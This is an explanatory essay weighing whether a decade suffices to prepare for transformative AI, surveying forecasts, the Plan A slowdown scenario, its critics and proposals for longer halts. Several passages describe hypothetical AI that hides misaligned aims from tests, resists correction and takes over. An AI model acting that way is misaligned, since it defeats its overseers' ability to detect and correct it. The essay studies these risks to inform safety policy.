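# Is ten years enough time to prepare for transformative AI?

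## What the question means and where the ten-year figure comes from

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Forecasters disagree about when it will arrive, with estimates ranging from next year to the second half of the century. A ten-year timeline would put its arrival around the end of 2036. The question is whether people could by then do the safety research, build the institutions and pass the laws that such a change would require. Ten years is a working assumption, and several prominent forecasters now expect transformative AI much sooner.

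Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined "transformative AI" for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. His looser definition is AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Under his more detailed definition, an AI system would qualify if it could do everything human scientists do in developing another technology that then drove such a transition. It would also qualify if it could do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of the world's wages, at roughly the cost of human workers. Finally, it would qualify if it drove the transition directly, as a leap in surveillance or autonomous weapons might. The system wouldn't need a humanlike mind, and it could have large gaps in its abilities. Superintelligence,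 meaning AI much better than the best humans at almost all mental work, would very probably be transformative, but AI could transform the world without being superintelligent.

The horizon is the time from now until transformative AI arrives. The lead time of a piece of preparation is the time from its start until it works in practice, which is usually longer than the time needed to finish it. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that a book has a lead time of about five years, because the author must plan it, win a contract, write it, wait for the publisher, and then wait another year or more for it to have much effect.

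Preparation that starts after a delay *d* and has lead time *L* is ready in time if *d* + *L* is less than the horizon *H*. If safety depends on two preparations that can proceed at the same time, both are ready only when the slower one finishes. If one has to wait for the other, their lead times add. Suppose, using invented numbers, that researchers need six years to learn which tests reveal a dangerous system, and that governments then need five more to write those tests into law and staff an agency to run them. The whole sequence takes eleven years, although each job takes less than ten.

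Much of the technical work in dispute concerns alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, even when nobody is checking. The time left for that work depends partly on the length of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. People could keep preparing during a long takeoff, when powerful AI would already exist, but they would need to have nearly everything in place before a short one.

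Estimates of how long takeoff will last differ widely. In *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, takeoff goes from the full automation of coding to superintelligence within a year. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which on its own would stretch the same takeoff from late 2027 to mid-2029. Ord expects a more gradual takeoff. According to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a summary of his views, he pictures thousands of researchers and AI systems working together, with AI taking over coding and simple experiments first. He also thinks progress might level off even if AI could replace the full range of human research skills.

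### Ten years until what?

A forecast of "ten years" can mean ten years until any of several quite different events. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six, from the development of a system with a specified ability to the death of everyone alive. Four of them are directly relevant to preparation.

The earliest is probably the automation of AI research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the AI Futures Project's latest forecast, marks it by the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher", which is roughly when a company would rather have AI and no human researchers than the best human team in the world and no AI. Superintelligence comes next. The same forecast includes a milestone close to it, AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks and could therefore automate all white-collar work. Mowshowitz expects this to follow quickly, since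 a company with automated researchers would use them to build better AI.

Visible economic change is a separate milestone because it requires AI to spread through firms and laboratories as well as to exist. Ord's examples are half of all people becoming permanently unemployable, or the global rate of technological progress doubling. Another milestone is the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome in practice. Mowshowitz distinguishes this from a visible AI takeover and expects people to gradually lose the ability to change course, so the point could pass before most of them noticed.

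The answer depends on which event is chosen, because different preparations are needed at different times. Support for people who lose their jobs to AI has to work by the time the jobs go. Alignment is needed much earlier. Lifland and colleagues warn that a company which used a misaligned AI researcher to design its successors would put everyone in an extremely bad position, and that China could probably steal the method for training such a system, and perhaps the system itself. If they are right, the time to prepare for alignment and computer security runs out when AI research is automated, even if employment still looks normal. Safety work could therefore have far less than ten years even if mass unemployment is a decade away, and a government that waited for job losses would start too late.

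Ord sets his own threshold at the point when the world changes dramatically, because most plans should produce their benefits before then and those that take longer are likely to be seriously disrupted. This threshold makes sense for someone choosing a career. But his examples also include the point at which a misaligned AI would be able to take over, which could come years before the economic effects he groups with it.

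### From a short forecast to a long one

In May 2016, even the claim that transformative AI might arrive within 20 years needed defending. Karnofsky put the chance at 10% or more, a view he called moderately robust, but he was highly confident only that it was at least 1%. Surveys of AI researchers pointed to a similar figure, but he thought most respondents had answered without much reflection, and he found trends in computing power of little help. He gave more weight to long discussions with three young researchers, Dario Amodei (who now runs the AI company Anthropic), Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. They discussed which abilities AI still lacked. The list of unsolved problems did not look especially long, and none clearly required a decade or more of trial and error. Karnofsky acknowledged that the three were his friends and not a representative sample, and that much of his case rested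 on conversations he could not document.

A 10% chance was enough for Karnofsky's purpose because transformative AI would have such large effects. Open Philanthropy looked for causes where an unlikely success would matter enormously, and it was about to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority. Karnofsky wrote that AI would probably have remained one of its focus areas even without the 10% estimate, but that the estimate was important to ranking it so high. To show that he did not give such estimates readily, he gave meat grown from stem cells a chance of 5% or less of competing with ordinary meat over the same 20 years.

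By 2025, forecasts that had once counted as short were considered long, according to *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*, an essay by former OpenAI board member Helen Toner (2025). Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, people with "short" timelines thought very advanced AI might be 10 to 20 years away, and that work should begin at once because preparation could take that long. People with "long" timelines saw no sign of it arriving in the next 30 years and thought preparation premature. Three years later, many on the long side were themselves saying 10 or 20 years, the same range the short side had earlier given as a reason to start preparing. On the short side, as Ord recounts, Amodei was writing that AI amounting to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would almost certainly exist by 2030. Ord also cites the forecasting site Metaculus, where the average forecast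 for human-level AI fell from about 50 years away to about 5 over five years.

Karnofsky's 20 years end in 2036, as does a ten-year horizon that starts at the end of 2026. Someone who starts preparing for that date now has half the time that someone who acted on his argument in 2016 had, and can no longer finish work that takes 15 years.

The vocabulary has since shifted again. In *Timelines are getting crazy short*, Häggström (2026) writes that enormous changes "may well happen within months rather than years".

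### The spread of forecasts at the end of 2026

Much of the newest movement comes from one report by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. After spending three months inside Anthropic, METR estimated in November 2026 that the company was making AI progress at about twice the historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by any figure between 1.3 and 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone now speeds up progress 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, the probability of such a speed-up by November was below 4% in even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model.

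They responded by extending several recent trends, including the growing share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI carries out. Most of these simple extrapolations put the superhuman AI researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028, and a fuller model, restricted to runs that matched METR's speed-up, gave dates as early as February 2027. Their forecasts had already been getting earlier. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for the full automation of coding (the date by which he thinks it is as likely as not to have happened) had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. A model that was so wrong about the present in August may not predict next year reliably. The forecasters say they published in a hurry and may have made errors, though they doubt that any would overturn the main conclusion. Mowshowitz thinks the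 update points in the right direction, but still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

Other recent forecasts come from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and his guests. Paul Christiano, who once led AI safety work at the US government's AI Safety Institute, gave his forecast in the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). Patel explained his own change of mind in the essay *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026). Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued with Kokotajlo in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). The panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) is the broadest group. It includes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters, who are people with an outstanding record of prediction.

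| Forecaster and date | Milestone | Forecast | Does it leave ten years? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely during 2027 | No |
| The same | AI able to automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | No, or barely a year at the upper figure |
| Christiano, in Patel, November 2026 | Superintelligence | About one chance in three within a year | Unclear: he names no median |
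| Patel, November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030 | No |
| Erdil, in Patel, November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 | Yes, about 14 years |
| Ord, 2026 | AI that could take over if misaligned and is doubling the rate of scientific progress | Median 2038 | Yes, about 12 years |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, April–May 2026 | AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050 | Yes, about 24 years |
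| The same, superforecasters | The same | Median 2047 | Yes, about 21 years |

These numbers depend on different assumptions. Lifland and colleagues, like Christiano, assume that nobody deliberately slows development. The institute's dates are conditional on the milestone arriving before 2100, to which the median expert gives 80%. They also refer to the year in which most of the panel would agree that such AI exists, which may be some time after it first does. The more distant forecasts are also older. The institute's survey closed in May, and both it and Ord's essay predate the METR report. While the survey was still open, METR measured a new Anthropic model that could complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3 hours and 6 minutes. The experts' median guess for the best result by the end of the year was 3.4 hours, and the model came close to that with seven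 months left.

Old evidence cannot be the whole explanation, because Erdil already had the METR report when he spoke on 27 November and still named 2040. He and Kokotajlo disagree about what happens once AI does the research. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research becomes fully automatic in 2027, and that progress then probably accelerates a great deal. For progress to accelerate as much as he expects, AI systems must find ways to get much more out of a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed stock of data, use what they find to build better systems, and repeat this long enough to make about ten years of progress in six months. Erdil gives that a 10–20% chance over the next three years, and Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. If Kokotajlo is right, the various events people might be forecasting would happen close together, so it hardly matters which one they mean,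 but if Erdil is right, the events could be years apart.

The experts on the institute's panel gave different forecasts for different milestones. They gave a 25% chance that AI would outperform professionals across the board by 2039, or roughly 20% after allowing for the possibility that this does not happen this century. They also gave, on average, a 35% chance that AI's impact on society by 2040 would rank with agriculture or the rise of humans. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the first comes from medians and the second from averages. Still, they fit Karnofsky's point that AI could transform the world without matching people at everything, and they suggest that the panel expects transformative AI sooner than the 2050 median implies. That median also limits how far Toner's observation applies. It is 24 years away, longer than the "long" forecasts she had in mind, so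 the change she described went further among people close to AI development than among experts at large.

Ten years is shorter than the median forecasts of Ord, Erdil and the institute's panel, but several times longer than Patel and the AI Futures Project now expect. A median later than 2036 also doesn't guarantee ten years to prepare. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five. Christiano puts the risk of an AI takeover in the next year alone closer to 10% than to 1%. How to plan for a range of possible dates is a separate problem.

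People who take ten years as a working assumption give three different answers. Some think it is enough time if governments and companies deliberately limit how fast AI capabilities grow, as the AI Futures Project proposes in its Plan A. Others think learning to control superintelligence will take several decades, so ten years is too short however well people use it. A third group expects AI to spread through the economy slowly enough for society to adapt along the way, so they see no need to be ready by a fixed date.

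## The view that ten years is enough if progress is deliberately slowed

The most detailed case that a decade could be enough is *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, released in July 2026. It describes Plan A, a policy under which the United States and China agree to slow AI development so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Thomas Larsen, one of the six authors, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim was to spread development over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

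Daniel Kokotajlo and his coauthors do not claim that any ten years would be enough. In a July 2026 interview, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo said he did not expect anyone to solve alignment in time on the present course. He was unsure whether a decade would be enough even with a slowdown, and thought it probably wouldn't be if only humans did the research. His hope depends on governments holding AI below superintelligence for years while systems as able as top human experts do most of the alignment work. He and his coauthors put the chance that anything like this happens at 5–20%.

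### The schedule from 2027 to 2040

In the scenario, AI improves along recent trends through 2027 and 2028, disrupts several professions and becomes the main issue in the 2028 presidential election. The new US government wants to slow its own companies but fears losing to China, so it proposes that both countries slow down together. On this view, China could plausibly accept, because it shares some of the same fears and, being behind, would gain from an enforced tie.

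Neither government trusts the other, so the agreement has to hold even if both try to cheat. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains how in *Introducing Plan A* on Astral Codex Ten. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, so the two governments can order them to supply only licensed buyers, and can send inspectors to check. Existing chips are harder to account for, but most are in data centres too large to hide easily, and sales records lead to many of the others. The scenario estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. Each country then moves its chips into licensed data centres that the other may monitor. AI development stops for about six months in 2029 while the governments set this up.

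In the early 2030s, companies start training more capable systems again, under a limit that both countries raise at the same time and by the same amount. The companies stay private, but they must publish how they train their systems. The paper predicts that slower progress and published methods will let firms in many countries catch up, so that no company or government gains a monopoly.

The ceiling on AI capabilities stops rising in the mid-2030s, when AI matches top human experts in nearly every profession. Without the deal, AI would have reached that level in 2030. Companies are still allowed to run more copies, and the economy roughly doubles each year. By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have paid work, and a "citizen's dividend" supports the rest. Meanwhile the AI systems work on alignment, and their developers keep them contained until they trust them. Around 2040 governments give well-aligned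 AI the final say over a few matters, such as the use of nuclear weapons, and the move to superintelligence begins. If alignment is still unsolved, the halt can continue under the plan.

AI that can do most people's jobs is already transformative by Karnofsky's definition, so under Plan A transformative AI arrives by the mid-2030s. The plan delays superintelligence. This leaves little extra time to prepare for mass unemployment (the dividend starts in 2033), but it gives alignment researchers several years with very capable systems that are not yet superintelligent. Ten years without a slowdown could instead mean a long wait with weaker AI, followed by a takeoff lasting a year or less.

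The deal's 2029 start date in the scenario is already a problem, because when Kokotajlo gave the interview, his median forecast for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028. Under the project's November forecast, a superhuman AI researcher is likely during 2027, which leaves even less time. Kokotajlo now wishes the scenario had shown the United States regulating its own companies first and then asking China to match it. He thinks China would take that offer more seriously, and he worries that a breakthrough could come while the two sides were still negotiating.

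### How a decade could be enough

Kokotajlo gives several reasons why alignment will take more than a few months. A capable, misaligned system might hide its aims until it no longer needed to, so tests could miss the failures that matter most. Developers will probably have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and may have to abandon a design and start again. Safer designs may also be slower or more expensive to train.

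*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* suggests that a sufficient science of alignment might take hundreds to thousands of years of progress at human speed. Kokotajlo imagines a billion trustworthy AI researchers thinking 100 times as fast as people, and finds that they could plausibly finish in a few years. At that speed, the five years from 2035 to 2040 would hold 500 years of thinking. If every step had to wait for the one before, that would cover only the lower part of the range. The calculation is also generous, because experiments don't run 100 times faster just because the researchers think faster, and people still have to check the results. Alexander writes of about ten years of such research, but the scenario's dates allow about half that.

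The speed-up is worth having only if the AIs doing the research are honest, and making them honest is itself part of the alignment problem. The argument in the scenario is that systems at this level may be similar enough to today's for imperfect methods to get useful work out of them. Human researchers would first use that work to make the systems more trustworthy, before relying on them for the harder problem. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls the scenario the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, but he still expects people working with AI on alignment to settle on wrong answers.

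*Five counterintuitive insights* argues that how governments use the decade matters more than its length, and that five well-used years could reduce the risk more than ten poorly used ones. It puts the chance of a "great future" at 95% if the world carries out ten years of Plan A well, 50% if it spends ten years under crude limits on computing power that treat safety research like any other AI work, and 20% with no slowdown. The gap between the two ten-year slowdowns is wider than the gap between the crude one and none at all. These figures are one person's judgements, and the 95% applies only if events follow the scenario. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even if countries adopt the plan. A pause that comes too early could also produce research that later designs make useless, as might have happened if the world had stopped to study safety before the invention of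 the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

The project's tabletop exercises point the same way. It has run about 100, with people playing governments, companies and AI systems. In about ten, the United States and China had already informally agreed to something like Plan A, and these games ended much better on average. Roughly two went wrong in the way the essay warns about. Governments cut computing power heavily without seeing how companies used what remained. As a result, few people could work with advanced AI, and the AI could not do alignment research. After several years with little progress, a new administration lifted the limits and misaligned AI took over. The plan's designers also ran the games, so the results illustrate their reasoning more than they test it.

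### Why the authors do not ask for longer

If alignment might need centuries of work, a slowdown of 30 years looks safer than one of ten. The authors' main reason for not proposing 30 years is that agreements break down over time. Alexander points to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which barely lasted two years, and to the US–Russian arms treaties, which lasted decades before they lapsed. One author estimates a 50% chance that a slowdown agreement would break down or seriously degrade within ten years. If the risk were constant, it would be about 7% a year, and the agreement would have a one-in-four chance of lasting 20 years. It would also have about a one-in-three chance of failing between 2029 and 2035, before the AI researchers on whom the plan depends had done much of their work.

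Hidden computing power is the second reason. Alexander assumes that each side conceals the 1.5% of its chips that inspectors fail to find and uses them to build the most dangerous AI it can. The scenario team calculates that such a project would need somewhat more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI. A legal programme that stood still for longer than that could fall behind. *Five counterintuitive insights* gives a smaller median estimate for a well-run secret Chinese project, about 0.5% of the world's computing power. It still puts the risk at around 20% that a secret project overtakes the legal ones or is on course to do so. The team disagreed about these figures while writing the scenario, and *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges substantial uncertainty.

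Kokotajlo responds to the concern that a secret project could move much faster. He argues that if 1% of the world's computing power could produce superintelligence in two years, the leading companies, with vastly more, could probably do it within months. Anyone who fears hidden projects would then also have reason to fear the present race. This is a good argument for some kind of deal, but it doesn't show that a ten-year deal would be safe.

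The third reason is that better chips and methods could eventually let a university's computer train a system that today needs a giant data centre, and inspectors could not find every machine of that size. Alexander adds that a long delay would also postpone whatever help AI could give against nuclear war or engineered pandemics, a consideration the main scenario leaves out. He thinks this alone would justify a somewhat longer wait than the other reasons do, though still decades rather than centuries.

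All of these reasons concern how long a slowdown could last or would be worthwhile, and none is evidence about how long alignment takes. Alexander says the scenario moves to superintelligence soon after the 2040 handover only to keep the story going, and that if well-aligned AI asked for time until 2100, people should agree. Kokotajlo says that evidence that agreements could hold for decades would be a strong argument for something closer to a complete shutdown, and one person who worked on the project would already prefer a delay of more than 25 years. The decade is therefore best read as the authors' guess at how much time the world could get, and their hope that AI labour would make it enough.

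### If the agreement breaks down

Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that the plan would make a failed agreement much more dangerous. The plan holds back software but lets companies keep adding chips, which would speed up any later race. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. In the scenario, computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Those two tenfold increases by 2033 would make an explosion about 25 times as fast, and the four by 2040 would make it roughly 600 times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

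The plan accounts for this problem. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, and China would build its own in Canada. The rival could seize these centres, but their owners would destroy the chips first. New chips would also stop working unless the rival kept sending a code. If the deal collapsed, both countries would lose the computing power they had added under it.

Davidson doubts that either would go through with this. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that attacks expects retaliation. Under Plan A, the threat of destroying a cheater's data centres is supposed to deter cheating, but fear of retaliation would discourage a country from carrying it out. By then the economy would depend on AI, and governments would also have to destroy chip factories and robots to stop a rival from quickly rebuilding. Kokotajlo accepts that the damage would be huge and says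 it should be, so that countries act only against the gravest threats. He also accepts that they might lose their nerve if the danger seemed modest, but thinks the world would still be better off for the years of research and public scrutiny. The plan therefore depends heavily on governments judging the danger correctly, and Kokotajlo's greatest worry is that regulators will approve a dangerous system because they wrongly think it is safe.

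Davidson would instead start by banning new data centres and chip factories while letting software improve slowly. Governments could add chips later if needed but would struggle to give up chips they already had. Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative and says he would be very happy with it. He still prefers the original version because nobody can uninvent an algorithm, and because new methods are more likely than extra chips to break existing safety techniques. Plentiful computing power would also let developers use a safe design that was ten times less efficient. Davidson accepts that last advantage and isn't sure which version is safer.

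Which of them is right depends partly on how dangerous the default path is. Davidson notes that if an intelligence explosion would almost certainly kill everyone anyway, making it faster adds little risk. But if a shortage of computing power would have prevented one, and the risk of extinction was only 10%, a failed Plan A could make matters much worse. Someone like Erdil, who thinks an explosion is unlikely in the next few years, therefore has more to fear from a failed deal than Kokotajlo does. Davidson also worries that China would emerge from a failed deal much closer to the United States than it is now. Still, he is sympathetic to the plan, and thinks it reduces the risk of an AI takeover by more than it raises the risk of Chinese dominance.

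### Objections to the scenario and to planning

Richard Ngo, who commented on drafts of the scenario, complains in *Selective Optimism* that it mixes forecasts with wishes, so readers can't tell which events the authors recommend. According to Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Ngo would also have removed the dates, put less emphasis on a race with China, and had people hand authority to AI more slowly. Ngo also expects AI to spread through the economy more slowly than it does in the scenario. Larsen replied that people in Washington already think in terms of a race, and pointed to a supplement that separates the recommendations from the predictions. Kokotajlo concedes that the scenario should have been clearer. The authors would also prefer a slower handover, which is another reason not to treat 2040 as the date by which they expect the work to be finished.

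Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, rejects the whole approach. He thinks a detailed plan made in advance leaves too little room for trial and error, and that giving governments control over research and computing power risks repression. He also doubts the scenario's economics, including 50% growth in 2032. He would handle most risks by muddling through, as societies usually have. He argues that if the world had paused at GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, people would understand AI much less well than they do now.

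The project answered him in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, which contrasts his criticism with the "constructive" criticism of Davidson, Ngo and the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn. It argues that the plan allows ten more years of trial and error before superintelligence, and that the plan keeps raising capabilities to the top-expert level because a pause at the level of GPT-2 would have taught researchers little. On state power, it says that the US government can already inspect data centres and block the release of models, and that publishing research would let everyone else see what officials see. In the discussion below the reply, one author conceded that the plan involves governments in AI more than they are now. Several readers thought the reply treated ordinary disagreements as misrepresentations. They have a point on state power, since Krier could understand the plan and still distrust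 the officials who would run it.

Both sides want to learn by trial and error, but they disagree about whether the world could recover from the errors. That depends on whether superintelligence is near. Mowshowitz, who takes the plan seriously without endorsing it, says that anyone who doesn't expect superintelligence soon should oppose the plan, because it would have real downsides and achieve little.

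### Would AI stay at the human level?

Plan A needs AI to remain at about the level of top experts for roughly five years while billions of copies do research. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's launch post, one reader objected that limits on data centres could not guarantee this, because somebody might discover a much more efficient way for machines to learn, and then even modest hardware could run a superhuman system. The reader would restrict the sharing of AI research, whereas Plan A requires companies to publish it.

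Others replied that the plan also limits progress in algorithms, and one commenter estimated that about 90% of that progress depends on having a lot of computing power. An author added that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe. But *Five counterintuitive insights*, by the same authors, estimates that secret projects could use 38% of all capability progress if companies published their training methods, compared with 7% under strict secrecy. A breakthrough would also be more dangerous late in the decade, when there would be far more chips to run it on.

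Kokotajlo's own example shows how the halt might fail. A company begins work on AI that learns continually on the job, which could make it much more capable but also undermine existing alignment methods. Because research is public, other companies and governments would notice quickly. But if the company's own regulator thought the work was safe, a foreign government could only argue, apply ordinary diplomatic pressure such as tariffs, or threaten to destroy the data centres. Openness makes it hard to exceed the ceiling in secret, but governments would still have to agree, case by case and for years, on what counts as exceeding it.

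## The view that several decades are needed

Plan A relies on AI as capable as top human experts to do most of the alignment research within a decade. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that has worked on alignment since the early 2000s, thinks this is too risky. It wants governments to stop AI development before such systems exist and not let it resume until alignment is solved, which could take decades. ControlAI, a campaign group, has proposed banning superintelligence for at least 20 years. Oliver Habryka, whose organisation Lightcone helped to produce *AI 2040*, would try to gain more than 25 years. *AI 2040* itself includes a full shutdown as an alternative called Plan S, and one of its authors says Plan S might be better than Plan A.

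### Why a decade might be too short

MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), written mainly by Rob Bensinger, gives the argument in full. Developers make today's AI behave well by finding failures, adjusting the training and trying again. That works only as long as people can survive the failures. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would resist correction and could kill everyone, so developers may have to succeed on what Bensinger calls the "first critical try".

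Practice on weaker systems helps less than it seems to, because an AI that cannot take over is in a different situation from one that can. Bensinger compares such practice to testing whether someone would abuse real power by giving them power in a board game while they know you are watching.

A good enough theory could make up for the lack of practice. If researchers understood how training produces an AI's goals, they could predict what it would do in untested circumstances. Present methods have no such theory. The best known, reinforcement learning from human feedback, makes an AI more likely to give answers that people rate highly. It rewards behaviour, but many different goals can produce the same behaviour. Bensinger gives the example of a tiger that has learned not to eat its trainer but has not come to want the trainer to live.

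The argument for decades depends on how far away that theory is, which is the part with the least evidence. *The Problem* says that MIRI could "easily see it taking multiple generations of researchers", but offers no calculation. In his 2025 talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher, who works on MIRI's policy proposals, said only that people "might need a lot of time". Bensinger also doubts that money would speed up the work much. Whoever ran a crash programme would have to recognise a wrong solution and be willing to reject every proposal if necessary, and he thinks too few people can do that. He concludes that the odds of aligning a superintelligence built within the next decade are extremely low.

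The argument that decades are needed because there is only one attempt is open to challenge. In the discussion below *The Problem*, one commenter argued that AI might stay at about the human level for several years before going far beyond it. During that time, researchers could study real cases of misalignment, get research help from these systems and use them to guard against stronger ones. The commenter still put the risk of an AI takeover at about 35%. Another participant agreed that a gradual takeoff would help, but doubted that a three-year window would change the conclusion. A gradual takeoff would weaken the board-game comparison by giving researchers many attempts with systems close to the dangerous level, but they would still have to succeed on the first try with a system capable of taking over.

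### The proposed halts

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the halt that MIRI's governance team wants. The United States and China would lead it and press every other country to comply. The draft bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the ban would prevent anyone from training even that model again. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the hardware in a monitored facility. People could still use existing AI and develop specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

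The halt would be global because a narrower one would gain little time. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, another country would probably reach the frontier within a couple of years.

Unlike Plan A, this agreement is meant to stop progress before AI can automate AI research. Its drafters expect early human-level systems to be either too weak to solve alignment quickly or too dangerous to trust with it. Stopping earlier is also easier to enforce, because once such systems exist, governments have to control what people run on their chips as well as what they train, which takes much more intrusive inspection. METR's finding that AI has already helped to double the pace of progress at Anthropic suggests that it may be getting late to stop before that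 point.

ControlAI's plan, *A Narrow Path*, has three phases. Countries would first pass laws and create institutions that could prevent superintelligence for 20 years. They would then build an international system strong enough to survive rivalry between states. Researchers would wait until then to work towards transformative AI that people could control. The plan's summary doesn't present the 20 years as an estimate of how long the science will take.

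In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's launch post, Habryka said he would accept either a version of Plan S or what he calls "Plan A*", which keeps much of Plan A but restricts the supply of chips instead of building huge data centres. He thinks the restriction alone could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

### What the extra decades would be for

ControlAI would use the time to build a science of intelligence, including ways to measure it. Its staff point out that nobody can currently predict an advanced AI's intelligence before developing it. With reliable measurements, regulators could limit capability directly instead of limiting computing power, which is only a rough substitute. ControlAI also wants engineering methods that make a system safe by design, so developers don't have to search for faults after training it.

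MIRI's drafters also point to problems that would remain even if alignment turned out to be easy, such as mass unemployment and the concentration of power in a few hands. They expect world leaders to want years to address these as well. One *AI 2040* author suggests that a few decades could also bring better public reasoning, monitoring tools that protect privacy, and a shift in the burden of proof onto developers.

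The most ambitious proposal is to make people more intelligent first. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's post suggested that humanity might be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the moon, in which case today's researchers may not be intelligent enough to solve it. The commenter imagined raising everyone's intelligence by three standard deviations, or about 45 IQ points. People that intelligent might find options nobody has thought of yet, just as we have noticed a danger from superintelligence that a population 45 points below ours might never have noticed.

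The scenario's author replied that this would take at least two generations. Most people would accept the technology only after seeing the first enhanced children grow up, so the change is at least 40 years away. More intelligent people might also build superintelligence sooner, since many of the people now racing to build it are very intelligent.

The two-generation estimate applies to a whole population. A small group of exceptional researchers could be ready earlier, though still not soon. A commenter who works on genetic enhancement now thinks their earlier proposal to edit adults' genes was far too optimistic, but considers changes made before birth quite likely to work within the next couple of decades. If that took 20 years, the first of these children would reach adulthood in the mid-2060s. One reader of *A Narrow Path* wanted to add intelligence enhancement as its final phase, but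 ControlAI's 20-year prohibition would have ended before these children started school.

Enhancement is therefore a reason to want 40 years or more, but does little to support a halt of 20 or 25. The case for those shorter halts has to rest on ordinary research, done without more capable AI to study or to help with the work.

### A date or a condition

If nobody can say how long alignment will take, that is a reason to stop AI development until researchers have met some standard, however long they need. It doesn't show that 20 years is enough and ten is not. MIRI's proposals mostly call for this kind of open-ended halt. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from its governance team, calls for a halt until there is "justified confidence" that work can resume without catastrophic risk, and says this could take decades. Scher and colleagues accept that a five-year pause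 might reduce the risk substantially. They want governments to prepare for a long halt because a short one might not be enough, and leaders could always end it early.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that alignment needs between 5 and 500 years of work, with each doubling within that range equally likely. A ten-year halt would then be long enough about 15% of the time, and a 20-year halt about 30%. If the agreement to halt also has a 50% risk of failing each decade, as estimated for Plan A, the chance that researchers finish in time falls to about 9% for a ten-year halt and 15% for a 20-year one. Even with no end date, it is only 17%. On these assumptions, a second decade is well worth having, but after that the planned length matters much less than whether the agreement holds.

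Ending a halt on a condition raises a different problem, which is how to tell when researchers have met it. The drafters suggest a strong alignment field with a record of solving problems over several years, agreement among experts that its methods will work on superintelligence, and a single, internationally monitored project to build it. Bensinger's argument makes the first two hard to interpret, because if success with weaker systems is poor evidence about superintelligence, a long record of such success is weak evidence too. Taken literally, his argument would rule out ever proceeding, but MIRI does not want a permanent ban. Its head, Malo Bourgon, told the Clearer Thinking podcast that it would be great to build a superintelligence one day if people could properly steer it. MIRI's position makes sense only if a mature theory can justify more confidence than tests alone.

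Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in September 2026, introducing a bill to ban superintelligence permanently in the United States, with prison sentences of up to 20 years. The bill would also pause advanced AI until regulations exist, according to the OECD's *US Lawmakers Propose Ban and Criminal Penalties for Superintelligent AI Development* (2026). The condition for ending that pause is much easier to meet than MIRI's, because a government can write regulations even if no one has solved alignment.

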